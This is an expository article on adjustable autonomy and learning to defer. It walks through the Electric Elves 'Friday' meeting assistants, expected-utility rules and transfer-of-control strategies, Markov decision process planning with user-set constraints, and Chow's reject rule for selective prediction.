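# When an AI system should hand over a decision: learning to defer, agent escalation and the earlier work on transfer of control

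## The question of when to hand a decision to someone else

Adjustable autonomy is a software agent's ability to vary how much it decides for itself, according to the situation. An agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, and adjusting its autonomy mostly means passing a particular decision to a person or taking one back. Researchers call either of these a transfer of control. Around 2000, people who built teams of cooperating agents, spacecraft controllers and desktop assistants worked on the subject. Machine-learning researchers later studied models that decline to answer some inputs (selective prediction) and models that pass some inputs to an expert (learning to defer). Designers of agents built on language models now face a similar choice when they decide which actions should wait for a person.

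### One meeting and four quantities

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that ran at the University of Southern California. It gave each researcher a software assistant named Friday. One of Friday's jobs was to tell the other attendees' assistants whether its user would reach a meeting on time. Suppose a meeting starts in five minutes and the user is across campus. Friday can announce that he will come, announce that he won't, or ask him.

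The choice depends on how well Friday would decide alone, using a location reading and some record of past behaviour, and on how well the user would decide. The user usually decides better because he knows his own intentions, but asking may interrupt him while he is driving or giving a lecture. Delay also matters, because the colleagues may already be sitting in the room and Friday cannot be sure that the user will answer quickly or has even seen the message.

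The simplest rule leaves delay aside. The agent hands over when the person's expected result, less the cost of asking, beats the agent's own. Write Q_H for the expected value of the person's decision, Q_A for the agent's and C for the cost of asking, and the condition is:

Q_H − C > Q_A

An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, with losses measured in minutes of people's time, Friday estimates a 90% chance that the user will attend a meeting with five colleagues. If Friday confirms and the user fails to appear, each colleague loses ten minutes, 50 in all. If Friday announces an absence and the user would have come, rearranging the meeting takes up 90 minutes of the group's time. Confirming therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes, against 0.9 × 90 = 81 for announcing an absence, so Friday's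 best guess is to confirm. If the user always knows the right answer and takes 3 minutes to reply, asking him has an expected loss of 3 minutes, 2 less than guessing.

The loss from delay is also subtracted on the left-hand side. Suppose the five colleagues have already sat down and a reply takes two minutes on average. Waiting then uses up 10 minutes of their combined time, which brings the total loss from asking to 13 minutes. Friday should therefore confirm without asking, even though the user still knows better.

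The losses caused by asking and by delay are hard to quantify. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, tried to do so for email notifications. The loss from an interruption depends on what the user is attending to, which a computer can only estimate from the calendar, the time of day, sound in the office and keyboard activity. They therefore calculate the expected loss from an alert by weighting the loss in each possible state of attention by that state's probability and adding the results. For delay, they define classes of urgency, give each class a rate of loss per unit of time, and weight the rates by the probability that a message belongs to each class. The system sends an alert when the loss it would prevent by bringing the message to the user sooner exceeds the expected loss from interrupting.

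*Coordinates* (2002) describes a forecasting system that relies on users to assign dollar values to interruptions of different kinds of meeting. The system combines those values with the probability that the user is actually in the meeting. Its results can therefore be no more accurate than the users' guesses about what their own attention is worth.

### Four rules from before 2002

Scerri and colleagues found four rules in earlier work for when an agent should give up a decision. The rules differ in which of these quantities they use.

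**Expected utility.** This is the comparison just described, which Scerri and colleagues credit to Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel. The credit fits loosely, since the alerting paper is about when to tell a user something and hardly discusses who makes a decision. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) is a closer match. It describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

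Each of those options has one value if the user wants the service and another if he doesn't, so its expected value is a straight line in p, the probability that he wants it. For example, acting might be worth 1 if he wants the service and 0 if he doesn't, doing nothing 0.2 and 0.8, and asking 0.8 and 0.6. Doing nothing is then best below p = 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and 0.75, and acting is best above 0.75. If the user is concentrating on something else, unwanted action does more damage, so the upper threshold rises and LookOut asks over a wider range of p.

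Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut did not address the possibility of a late or missing reply. This seems slightly unfair, because when a user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on p and then withdrew. But LookOut could withdraw because its model included nobody else waiting for the answer, whereas a Friday that withdraws leaves five people waiting in a room. The 2002 model adds the chance of no reply and plans what the agent should do next.

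In Scerri and colleagues' summary, Gunderson and Martin (1999) considered only uncertainty, and had the agent give up control whenever its uncertainty was high. Suppose every error reduces utility by L, asking reduces it by C, and the person is always right. The agent should then ask when (1 − p)L > C, where p is now the chance that its own answer is right, or equivalently when p is below 1 − C/L. For the group meeting, with L at 50 and C at 3, the threshold is 94%. So a fixed confidence threshold maximises expected utility if all errors are equally harmful and all interruptions are equally disruptive. Classifiers with a reject option often use such a threshold, but it goes wrong when the stakes vary from one decision to the next, as they do in anyone's calendar.

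Under the **serious harm** rule, the agent hands over a decision if its own mistake could do significant damage. Scerri and colleagues attribute the rule to *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998), a NASA paper on rovers and life-support systems for a crewed mission. The paper also gives harm as a reason to take control away from a person. By its definition, a rover that overrides a dangerous command is operating at a higher level of autonomy.

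The same paper includes a case in which an agent that always referred high-stakes decisions to a person would lose a spacecraft. In a simulated arrival at Saturn, the main engine overheats and the control software shuts it down. The spacecraft is in danger of flying past the planet, and Earth is too far away for a command to arrive in time, so the software starts the backup engine.

An agent may hand over a decision because it lacks the ability to make it. This reason comes from *TRAINS-95*, in which Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) describe a planner that helped a manager route trains between American cities. To force the manager to take part, they deliberately limited the planner to segments of fewer than four hops and had it choose among possible paths at random. In their sample dialogue, the manager wants to go from Atlanta to Syracuse, and the system asks for a route. Inability is easier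 to detect in a planner with a fixed limit on its range than in an assistant like Friday, which can always produce some guess about a meeting.

The rules can lead to different decisions even about meetings. In this example, asking always takes 3 minutes and the user's answer is always right. The uncertainty rule triggers when confidence is below 80%, and the harm rule triggers when an error could waste more than 150 minutes.

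| Situation | Expected utility | Uncertainty | Serious harm | Lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group meeting; 90% sure the user will come; a wrong confirmation costs 50 minutes | Hand over | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Chat with one colleague; 55% sure he will come; either error costs 5 minutes | Keep | Hand over | Keep | Keep |
| Meeting with the division director; 99% sure he will miss it; a wrong cancellation costs 200 minutes | Keep | Keep | Hand over | Keep |
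| Stand-up whose organiser accepts replies only from the invitee; a missing reply costs 1 minute | Keep, and send no reply | Keep | Keep | Hand over |

Expected utility is the best of the four rules in the table if its numbers are accurate, since each of the others considers only one part of it: the chance of error, the size of the loss, or the case where the agent's own decision is worth nothing. But the agent estimates its own reliability, and the estimate may be wrong. In the example of the director's meeting, Friday puts its reliability at 99%, so cancelling has an expected loss of 0.01 × 200 = 2 minutes. This is less than the 3 minutes lost by asking, so Friday cancels under this rule. If its true reliability in such cases is 95%, the expected loss is 10 minutes and it should have asked.

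One of the Friday agents in daily use wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalized from its training examples. Scerri and colleagues later built their system around expected utility, but they also let users forbid particular actions. That looks like a sensible concession to the harm rule, because a fixed prohibition still holds when the agent's probabilities are wrong.

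### Permission, information and control

So far "asking" has stood for a single act, but Friday's messages to its user can serve different purposes. An approval prompt asks the user to permit or refuse an action the agent has already chosen, such as cancelling the three o'clock meeting. A clarification request asks for missing information, such as whether he has left the building, while the agent keeps the task. In a full transfer of control, the user makes the decision and the agent carries it out.

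These differ in what the person can correct. Someone answering an approval prompt sees the proposed action and can stop it, but he has to notice what is wrong with it, and he may never learn what the alternatives were. Someone answering a clarification request may never see the action, so his accurate answer doesn't help if Friday learns that he is still at his desk and draws the wrong conclusion. They also differ in what happens if he doesn't reply. After an unanswered clarification request, the agent can fall back on its best guess. After an unanswered approval prompt, the cancellation normally doesn't happen. After an unanswered transfer, nobody has decided anything, and the harm from the delay keeps growing until someone does.

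The boundary between requesting information and handing over a decision is not always sharp. When the TRAINS-95 planner asked the manager for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse, it was formally requesting information, and it kept the planning task. But the manager's reply, to go via Charleston and Pittsburgh, settled most of the decision.

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same three actions for agents built on language models: requesting information, seeking authorization and returning control. They warn that escalation, which means passing a decision or a task to a person or to a more capable system, achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide well. In the terms of the simple rule, Q_H can be low, and a designer who assumes that the person is always right will hand over too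 often.

### What "rediscovery" can mean

Mirsky and colleagues belong to the research community around the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems conference, where much of the older work appeared. Their running example is an assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It may be free to move a routine appointment, but perhaps not to cancel an important meeting, and if it asks for confirmation too often it stops being useful. Friday had a similar problem some 24 years earlier. They call the choice between acting, asking, waiting and transferring control an established problem in adjustable autonomy, and criticize language-model researchers for failing "to look back at existing agent literature".

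Calling the later work a rediscovery could mean that later researchers asked the same question, found the same answer, or used earlier work without crediting it. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Two papers study the same problem to the extent that their definitions match on who may decide, whether the agent can take a decision back, which penalties count, and whether the person can fail to reply. Whether they share vocabulary proves little. A classifier that declines an input shares part of Friday's problem, because it may be wrong and asking carries a penalty, but there are usually no colleagues waiting in a room.

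Showing that two methods give the same answer means showing that they make the same choices under stated conditions. Scerri and colleagues did this for LookOut. They translated its options into their own model and found that the model made the same selections when there was no penalty for waiting. With a high penalty, the best choice could change, so the match was shown only for the case without one. Their comparison with the remotely operated robots of Goodrich and colleagues (2001) is weaker evidence. They assigned values for decision quality and delay by judgement, and their performance curves had the same general shape as the measured ones. Quite different models could probably produce a similar shape.

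**Use without credit** is the most serious charge. A missing citation does not prove it, because someone who had never heard of the earlier work would not cite it either. Proving it requires evidence of contact with the earlier work, such as a shared author, an acknowledgement, a citation in an earlier draft, or an unusual example or notation that two people would be unlikely to invent separately. A citation also does not prove that an author used the cited method, since authors often cite a paper for a passing point.

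Mirsky and colleagues complain that the adjustable-autonomy literature has been neglected, though they don't allege that it has been used without credit. They cite recent security incidents involving agents as evidence. This is weak evidence about what people have read, because a team could know the literature well and still ship an insecure system.

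## Transfer-of-control strategies in multi-agent teams

The simple rule, Q_H − C > Q_A, determines whether an agent should ask, but not what it should do if nobody answers. The Electric Elves developers had meant to study how software agents coordinate with one another, and came to this problem more or less by accident. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, draws lessons about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms, and describes all three as unanticipated.

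Ten people in one research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Five to ten Friday agents usually ran at once, day and night, and over the seven months they monitored nearly 700 meetings. Each Friday estimated its user's location from the user's calendar and computer activity, infrared signals inside the building, and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer. Besides meeting attendance, the agents handled lunch orders and a weekly auction that chose the presenter for the group's research meeting.

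### The first design and its four failures

The first version of Friday followed CAP, an earlier assistant that learned how its user liked to schedule meetings. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user what he wanted done. The learning algorithm C4.5 turned these records into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Friday also asked whether the user would like it to make such decisions alone in future. C4.5 used those answers to build a second tree, which determined whether Friday consulted the user or acted on its own.

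Initial tests were promising. But when the second tree's output was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers therefore added a timeout. After five minutes without a reply, Friday took the action that the first tree indicated. This helped, but Scerri and colleagues recorded four dramatic failures once the system was running around the clock.

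The cancelled meeting was between Milind Tambe, one of the paper's three authors, and the division director. Over-generalizing did so much damage because the decision trees did not account for how serious a mistake would be, so cancelling a meeting with the director was the same kind of output as cancelling a chat.

The Friday agent of David Pynadath, another co-author, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Pynadath had not replied before the timeout, so the agent had to make a decision it was not good at making. Postponing the meeting would have given him more time to reply and done much less harm than cancelling it.

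A third Friday agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other participants, and the agent did not plan far enough ahead to replace dozens of short delays with one long one.

In the fourth case, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002), which describes the whole system, reports what seems to be the same incident. C4.5 had learned a wrong rule from a few examples. Friday asked Tambe before acting, but followed the rule when he did not reply within five minutes.

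So the timeout contributed directly to two of the four failures. It was also poorly matched to how quickly people answered. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer on a handheld computer, and about two days to say whether they wanted to present. If reply times are exponential, meaning that a reply is equally likely in each coming minute however long the wait has already lasted, a five-minute limit expires before the reply 37% of the time at the workstation and 92% of the time on the handheld, where Friday was in effect deciding alone after a short pause.

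Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might have learned rules that handled all of this, but only from a very large amount of training data. They instead represented the costs and the chance of no reply explicitly.

### Strategies and their expected utility

They replace the timeout with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned, conditional sequence of handovers and schedule changes that runs until someone makes the decision. In their notation, H(5)A gives control to the human user for up to five minutes and then, if he has not answered, to the agent. H alone leaves the decision with the user permanently, and A has the agent decide at once. D is a coordination change, an action such as delaying the meeting that has an immediate downside but gains time for the decision. HDHA therefore means that the agent asks the user, delays the meeting if he does not reply, gives him more time, and finally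 decides itself if he still has not answered. When a strategy is written without numbers, they assume that each step happens at the best possible moment.

The problem has six parts: an agent, a joint activity, the agent's role, the constraints that tie its role to everyone else's, a decision, and a set of people or programs able to make the decision. For Friday, the activity is the meeting, and Friday's role is to see that its user arrives at the scheduled time. The constraint is that everyone arrives at the same time. The decision is whether the user will be there, and either the user or Friday can decide. Friday aims for the best result for the whole team, which may differ from what suits its user.

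Scerri and colleagues then compute what a strategy is worth from four ingredients.

- **Decision quality**, Q(t), is the expected value of a decision that a given party makes at time t. It can change with time, because a user knows better whether he will make a meeting when the meeting is close.
- **Response probability**, P(t), describes when the party in control is likely to decide. The area under the curve up to time t is the chance of an answer by then. The total can be less than one if the party may never answer.
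- **Wait cost**, W(t), is the loss that has built up by time t while the decision stays unmade. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.
- A **coordination change** has a size d, measured in minutes gained, and a price c.

If the party in control decides at time t, the team gains Q(t) − W(t). Nobody knows t in advance, so the expected utility of the strategy is an average over all the times at which the decision could arrive:

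EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) · [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

For a strategy with several steps, the integral splits at each handover. Under H(T)A, the user has control until time T and the agent decides then if he has not. Writing S(T) for the chance that he is still silent at T gives:

EU = ∫₀^T P_H(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The second term assumes that the agent can decide instantly. If the agent instead makes a coordination change at time s, the total cost of a decision at some later time t becomes:

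W(s) + [W(t − d) − W(s − d)] + c

The first part is the cost accumulated before the change. The part in brackets is the cost since the change, calculated as if it were d minutes earlier. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes cost only what they would have cost 15 minutes earlier, when the room was still empty.

These equations leave out C, the cost of interrupting the user. It returns in the version that the group actually ran.

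### A worked example and the three lemmas

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4, each minute of waiting subtracts 0.2, and reply times are exponentially distributed. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity there is no final deadline. If the agent hands over the decision permanently, the expected value is 10 minus 0.2 times the mean reply time in minutes. With a mean of 5 minutes, that is 9, compared with 4 if the agent acts alone. With a mean of 60 minutes, it is −2, so the agent should decide for itself. The two options are equal at a mean of 30 minutes.

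In the 5-minute case, the agent has no reason to take the decision back once it has handed it over. After 20 minutes of silence, the user's reply is still another 5 minutes away on average, and waiting those minutes does no more harm than waiting the earlier ones did. Apart from the harm the delay has already done, the agent's situation is the same as at the start, so it should keep waiting.

The example can also include a penalty of 20 if nobody has decided by minute 10, perhaps because the audience in a lecture hall gets up and leaves. With a mean response time of 5 minutes, the probability that the user still hasn't responded by then is e⁻², or 13.5%. Waiting indefinitely therefore loses another 2.7 on average and is worth about 6.3. If the agent takes the decision back just before minute 10, the user decides 86.5% of the time and the agent decides otherwise, so the decision is worth 9.19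 on average. The wait averages 4.3 minutes, which subtracts 0.86 and leaves a total of about 8.3.

Suppose the agent can also postpone the meeting once, just before minute 10. Postponing lowers utility by 2 and moves the penalty of 20 to minute 25. The table gives the expected utility of five strategies when the penalty applies.

| Strategy | Mean reply time 5 minutes | Mean reply time 60 minutes |
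|---|---|---|
| A: the agent decides at once | 4 | 4 |
| H: the user keeps control however long he takes | 6.3 | −18.9 |
| H(5)A: the agent decides after 5 minutes of silence | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| H(10)A: the agent decides just before minute 10 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| H(10)DH(15)A: the agent postpones just before minute 10 and decides just before minute 25 | 8.7 | 0.3 |

Scerri and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the condition under which adding a final A improves a strategy that leaves someone else in control. At some moment before the deadline, the expected loss from further waiting must be greater than the amount by which the other party's decision would be better than the agent's. In the example, the user's decision is better by 6. Without the penalty, the expected loss from further waiting is always 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the condition never holds. With the penalty, it is 1 + 20 = 21 just before minute 10, so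 the agent should take the decision back.

The lemma establishes whether the agent should take back control, but not when. In the example, the agent should wait until just before the penalty is due, even though, from shortly after minute 3, waiting indefinitely looks worse than deciding immediately. Another minute of waiting lowers utility by 0.2 but brings a nearly one-in-five chance that the user will answer, which would be worth 6 more than the agent's own guess. A five-minute timeout stops too early and loses more than a point of expected utility.

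If the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back, even if the total loss could become very large. Taking it back is worthwhile when the loss accelerates or the other party becomes less likely to answer. Meetings plausibly fit the first case, because the loss rises sharply once people are in the room.

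Lemma 1 also helps explain why the five-minute timeout cancelled Pynadath's research meeting. Suppose the agent's decision is worth −30 instead of 4, because the agent is likely to cancel something important. With the 5-minute mean, H(5)A is then worth −5.3, while waiting indefinitely is still worth 6.3. The user's decision is now worth 40 more than the agent's, and further waiting could lose at most 21, so the agent should never take control back. Postponing the meeting just before minute 10 and continuing to wait is better still, at 8.6.

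By Lemma 2, a coordination change belongs in a strategy if it lowers the expected wait cost by more than the cost of the change itself. This depends heavily on how fast people reply. In the table, postponing adds 0.4 when the mean reply time is 5 minutes and loses 2.8 when it is an hour, because the extra 15 minutes then bring a reply only 22% of the time. If the mean were one minute, the agent would almost never need to postpone, because it would wait ten minutes without a reply in only about one in 22,000 cases. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern for wait costs that grow exponentially, where the change was most valuable when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

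According to Lemma 3, for any number of coordination changes, some combination of decision qualities, reply times and penalties for waiting makes exactly that number optimal. This is a fairly weak result, since it shows only that such a case exists, but it rules out a universal limit such as "postpone at most once". In the example, if every postponement carries a penalty of 2, the agent is in the same position at minute 25 as at minute 10, so it should postpone again, and again at minute 40. That is uncomfortably close to the behavior of the Friday agent that moved one meeting almost 50 times. If the penalty instead rises from 2 to 4 to 6 as colleagues lose patience, the agent should postpone twice and then decide.

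It follows that no single strategy is best everywhere, and that a longer strategy can be worse than simply asking or simply acting.

### Planning for a user who moves around

In the equations above, the chance of a reply is fixed by the situation at the outset. But the situation can change: a user who walks from his office to the car park might take an hour to answer a message he would have answered in five minutes. The group therefore built Friday's planning around a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Its solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state to maximise the expected total reward. Friday found its policy by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that could follow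 it.

In its most general form, the state records who has control, whether anyone has answered, and the time. The agent can hand control to someone, make a coordination change or wait. Waiting is sometimes the best action even when the agent already has control, because it can guess much more accurately about a three o'clock meeting at ten to three than at noon. The version for meetings adds the user's location, the original and current meeting times and the meeting's status. It has about 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divides time very finely.

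A policy contains many strategies, and the user's movements determine which one Friday follows. Chalupsky and colleagues give a simple example. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks him what to do. If he is still absent at the starting time, it waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without his permission.

The reward for meetings has five terms, whose weights the developers chose:

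- the value of getting an answer from the user
- a cost for moving the meeting from its original time, which depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due to begin
- a cost for keeping the other attendees waiting, calculated from how late the user is likely to be
- the value of the meeting taking place, with an extra amount if the user is there
- the cost of contacting him, which is higher for a message to his phone than for a dialog box on his workstation

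The last of these is the C of the simple rule. The second also contains a fixed limit, since the penalty for moving a meeting becomes infinite at the fourth change. Scerri and colleagues say that Friday stopped making endless short postponements because it planned ahead, and one long delay has a higher expected utility than many short ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but the limit would have prevented a run of 50 postponements even without planning.

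### Constraints that users could set

A policy is optimal only for the probabilities and rewards in the model, and users sometimes knew that these were wrong for them. One user might know that he always answers when he is in his office, and another that he never wants a meeting at noon. Few of them could have written this as a reward function, so the developers gave them a tool for entering constraints. A constraint could forbid a state, forbid an action in a given state, or require that a state or action occur. Some users forbade Friday from moving any meeting to lunchtime. Others specified situations in which Friday could do nothing except ask them, so that they made those decisions themselves.

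A policy satisfies a prohibition only if the chance of breaking it is zero, and it satisfies a requirement only if the chance of meeting it is one. Constraints therefore spread backwards through the model. If a user's prohibitions rule out every action in a state, that state becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that might lead to it.

Scerri and colleagues changed value iteration so that each state has three entries: whether following the policy could break a prohibition, which requirements it will certainly meet, and its expected reward. The algorithm compares actions on the first entry, then the second, and uses expected reward only to break ties, so no expected gain can justify breaking a prohibition. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes precedence, and the agent can use the same entries to notify the user. They prove that the method works as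 intended.

The proof applies only within the model, so Friday can still end up in a state its user had forbidden if something happens that the developers gave a probability of zero. Users can also forbid too much. A user might rule out everything except asking, both before and after the meeting should have started. If he then fails to answer, his colleagues are left waiting for him in the room, as they were under the first design.

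To measure the effect of the constraints, the group pooled the ten distinct ones its users had supplied. Together they removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the model used for this test and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. Friday also computed its policy 28% faster, and 53% faster in an artificially enlarged model with 4,400 states. But even all ten constraints left a great many strategies open, and no individual user had supplied that many. Constraints could not replace the planner, because prohibitions alone would have left most of Friday's behaviour unspecified. Permission rules in today's coding agents have a similar purpose to these constraints.

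### How the system performed

The two main papers on Electric Elves give different figures for how often Friday moved meetings. Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 meetings and report that most users had about half of theirs delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel. For most users, Friday made at least half of these delays on its own. Chalupsky and colleagues, apparently writing about the same months, count 1,128 meetings, of which about a quarter (285) were rescheduled, 230 by the agents and 55 by hand. Neither paper explains the difference. In both, the agents made many changes on their own, and people still stepped in fairly often.

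Autonomous action worked well for the auctions. Each week the agents bid on their users' behalf, stating whether the user was able and willing to present. An auctioneer agent then chose whether to close the auction, wait for better bids or leave the decision to the human team leader. Scerri and colleagues list seven auctions. The agent settled five, and people settled the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Chalupsky and colleagues add one more auction, which the agent also settled. The agent closed one auction after only four bids, and one winner was willing but, according to his bid, not able to present.

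The auctions also did not need elaborate planning. Delay was roughly equally harmful in every auction and the bids followed a similar pattern, so under the model a single strategy should work for all of them. The developers replaced the general planner with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then let the agent choose. In the logs of three real auctions, the planner had closed with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the short program would have closed with 26%, 20% and 23%. This small test supports using the full planner only where conditions vary a lot from one decision to the next.

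According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the four failures recurred after the Markov decision process replaced the decision trees. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Group members ordered lunch through their agents so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop wondered about marketing to computers, and they sent each other very few emails about being late.

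People felt they had less privacy when a web page constantly showed where they were. Some began to arrive at meetings a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting. These users were adapting to the agent, which may be good for punctuality but makes the low number of errors harder to interpret.

Scerri and colleagues tested whether complex strategies were useful only in their own office. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers and computed the best strategy for each. In 70% of cases, it contained more than one transfer of control. When wait costs grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most competent party and leave it there. When they grew fast, it was usually to give that party a brief chance and then take the decision back. At intermediate rates, the best strategies varied much more in length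 but usually had fewer than eight steps. The 70% figure depends on the set-up, however, because wait costs always accelerated and every group included an agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else. By Lemma 1, taking control back tends to be worthwhile under these conditions.

The least obvious result came from varying the penalty for moving a meeting. As the penalty increased, the number of states in which Friday's policy was to ask its user rose and then fell. When the penalty is almost zero, Friday can safely move a meeting without asking, because a mistake hardly matters. When it is very high, Friday can be just as confident that it should leave the meeting where it is. Asking is most useful in between, where either choice could be wrong.

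The penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, for a partly different reason. When the penalty was low, Friday could again tolerate its own mistakes. When it was high, Friday decided alone because it could not risk a slow reply, even though its decisions were no better. So a designer who sees an agent ask less often cannot conclude that it has become more competent.

These results are counts of states in a policy, so a state that hardly ever occurs counts as much as one that occurs every day. They therefore show how the planner responds to its settings more than how often a real user would have noticed a difference.

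### Limits of the evidence

All the evidence from daily use comes from one research group, and the authors were among the users. They understood why Friday acted as it did and had good reason to put up with it. They report no error rates for the two designs, so the claim of improvement rests on the absence of repeated disasters. This is still useful evidence because the agents made many thousands of decisions about autonomy, but it can't separate the effect of planned handovers from that of simply putting a high penalty on cancelling.

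The developers set the reward weights by hand. When they varied three of them, small changes around the values in use made little difference to the policy. But the results were unstable at other values, especially for the weight on holding a meeting without the user, so another office could not safely copy the weights.

They also assumed that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, both to reflect the idea that a long delay is much worse than a short one and to simplify the mathematics. For a large meeting whose user is in his office, this puts the expected utility of waiting for him indefinitely at about minus seven trillion, against 14.6 if the agent decides at once. That loss is implausibly large for any meeting. The conclusion that Friday should never wait indefinitely is probably right for meetings, but figures like these do little to confirm it because they follow almost directly from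 the choice of curve.

The planner allows for a busy user being slow to answer, but it assumes that any answer he gives is correct. If he asks for a 15-minute delay, Friday's model has him arriving on time 15 minutes later. People are optimistic about how long it takes to cross a campus, and someone who answers in a hurry from a corridor may hardly have read the question.

Each Friday planned for one decision at a time. Ten questions sent to the same person will slow his reply to all of them, so the best strategy for each decision separately can be poor for the ten together. The Fridays also did not take each other's plans into account. If one was about to postpone a meeting anyway, another could have saved its user an interruption by waiting a minute. Scerri and colleagues left both problems to future work. The imbalance between questions and people is much greater when a few people supervise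 many machines. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) tried transfer-of-control strategies with many uncrewed aircraft and a few people in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*. Later models of time-critical and semi-autonomous systems deal more directly with people who are slow, busy or absent.

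## Selective prediction: models that decline to answer

In a much older line of work, a program decides whether to answer based only on how sure it is, whereas Friday's planner had to allow for its user's location, his colleagues' patience and the chance that he would never reply. In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out how a machine should read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, so he let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's paper.

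### Chow's rule

Chow assigns a loss to every outcome, and the machine takes the option with the smallest expected loss. In the simplest version, a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Let p be the probability of the most likely character, given the signal. Naming that character has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the machine should answer only when:

1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c

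With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If the machine assigns a probability of 85% to a character being a 3, naming it has an expected loss of 0.15, which is less than 0.2, so it answers. At 70%, the expected loss is 0.30, so it rejects the character. With only two classes, rejection never helps once c reaches 0.5, because the more likely class is right at least half the time.

The general version treats some errors as worse than others. Chow points out that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. If the machine's best answer has a 75% chance of being right and the only plausible error carries a loss of 0.3 instead of 1, the expected loss from answering is 0.075, so the machine should answer even though 75% is below the 80% threshold.

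This is the comparison Q_H − C > Q_A with a fixed number, −c, in place of Q_H − C. It also matches the uncertainty rule that Scerri and colleagues found in a 1999 paper by Gunderson and Martin, if c equals the cost of asking divided by the loss from an error. Chow had published this rule 42 years earlier. The reject option is therefore older than adjustable autonomy, and machine-learning researchers who use it did not need to learn it from Electric Elves. Any claim that they rediscovered work on adjustable autonomy has to concern things Chow left out, such as waiting for a reply and taking a decision back.

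*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the error rate follows from the reject rate. Suppose raising the rejection threshold c from 0.19 to 0.20 moves 1% of all characters from rejected to answered. Each of these has an error probability between 19% and 20%, so the overall error rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up these increases gives the error rate without checking any answers.

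Chow's rule only works if the probabilities are right, and he acknowledged in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A system that overestimates its own reliability will answer when it should have handed over the decision, as in the example of the director's meeting. The rule therefore depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right.

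### Coverage, selective risk and guarantees

Two numbers describe a classifier that can decline. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers itself, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. If g(x) is 1 when the classifier answers input x and 0 when it declines, and ℓ(x) is the loss from its answer, then:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 24 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 3%. The other 200 inputs do not count toward selective risk, so a classifier can reduce it to zero by answering one easy input correctly and declining the other 999. Researchers therefore plot selective risk against coverage, as a risk-coverage curve.

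A designer can also fix the acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk, instead of naming a cost. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both formulations, and Chow's 1957 paper included a system with the lowest error for a given reject rate. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* proves that fixing a cost and fixing a target risk lead to the same class of optimal strategies. The two numbers differ, however, because the cost c is the error probability of the hardest input worth answering, whereas selective risk is the average over that input and all the easier ones.

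*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) shows that a classifier can guarantee zero selective risk under two strong assumptions, that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a known set of candidates. The classifier keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers only where these candidates agree. Because the true rule is among them, a unanimous answer must be right.

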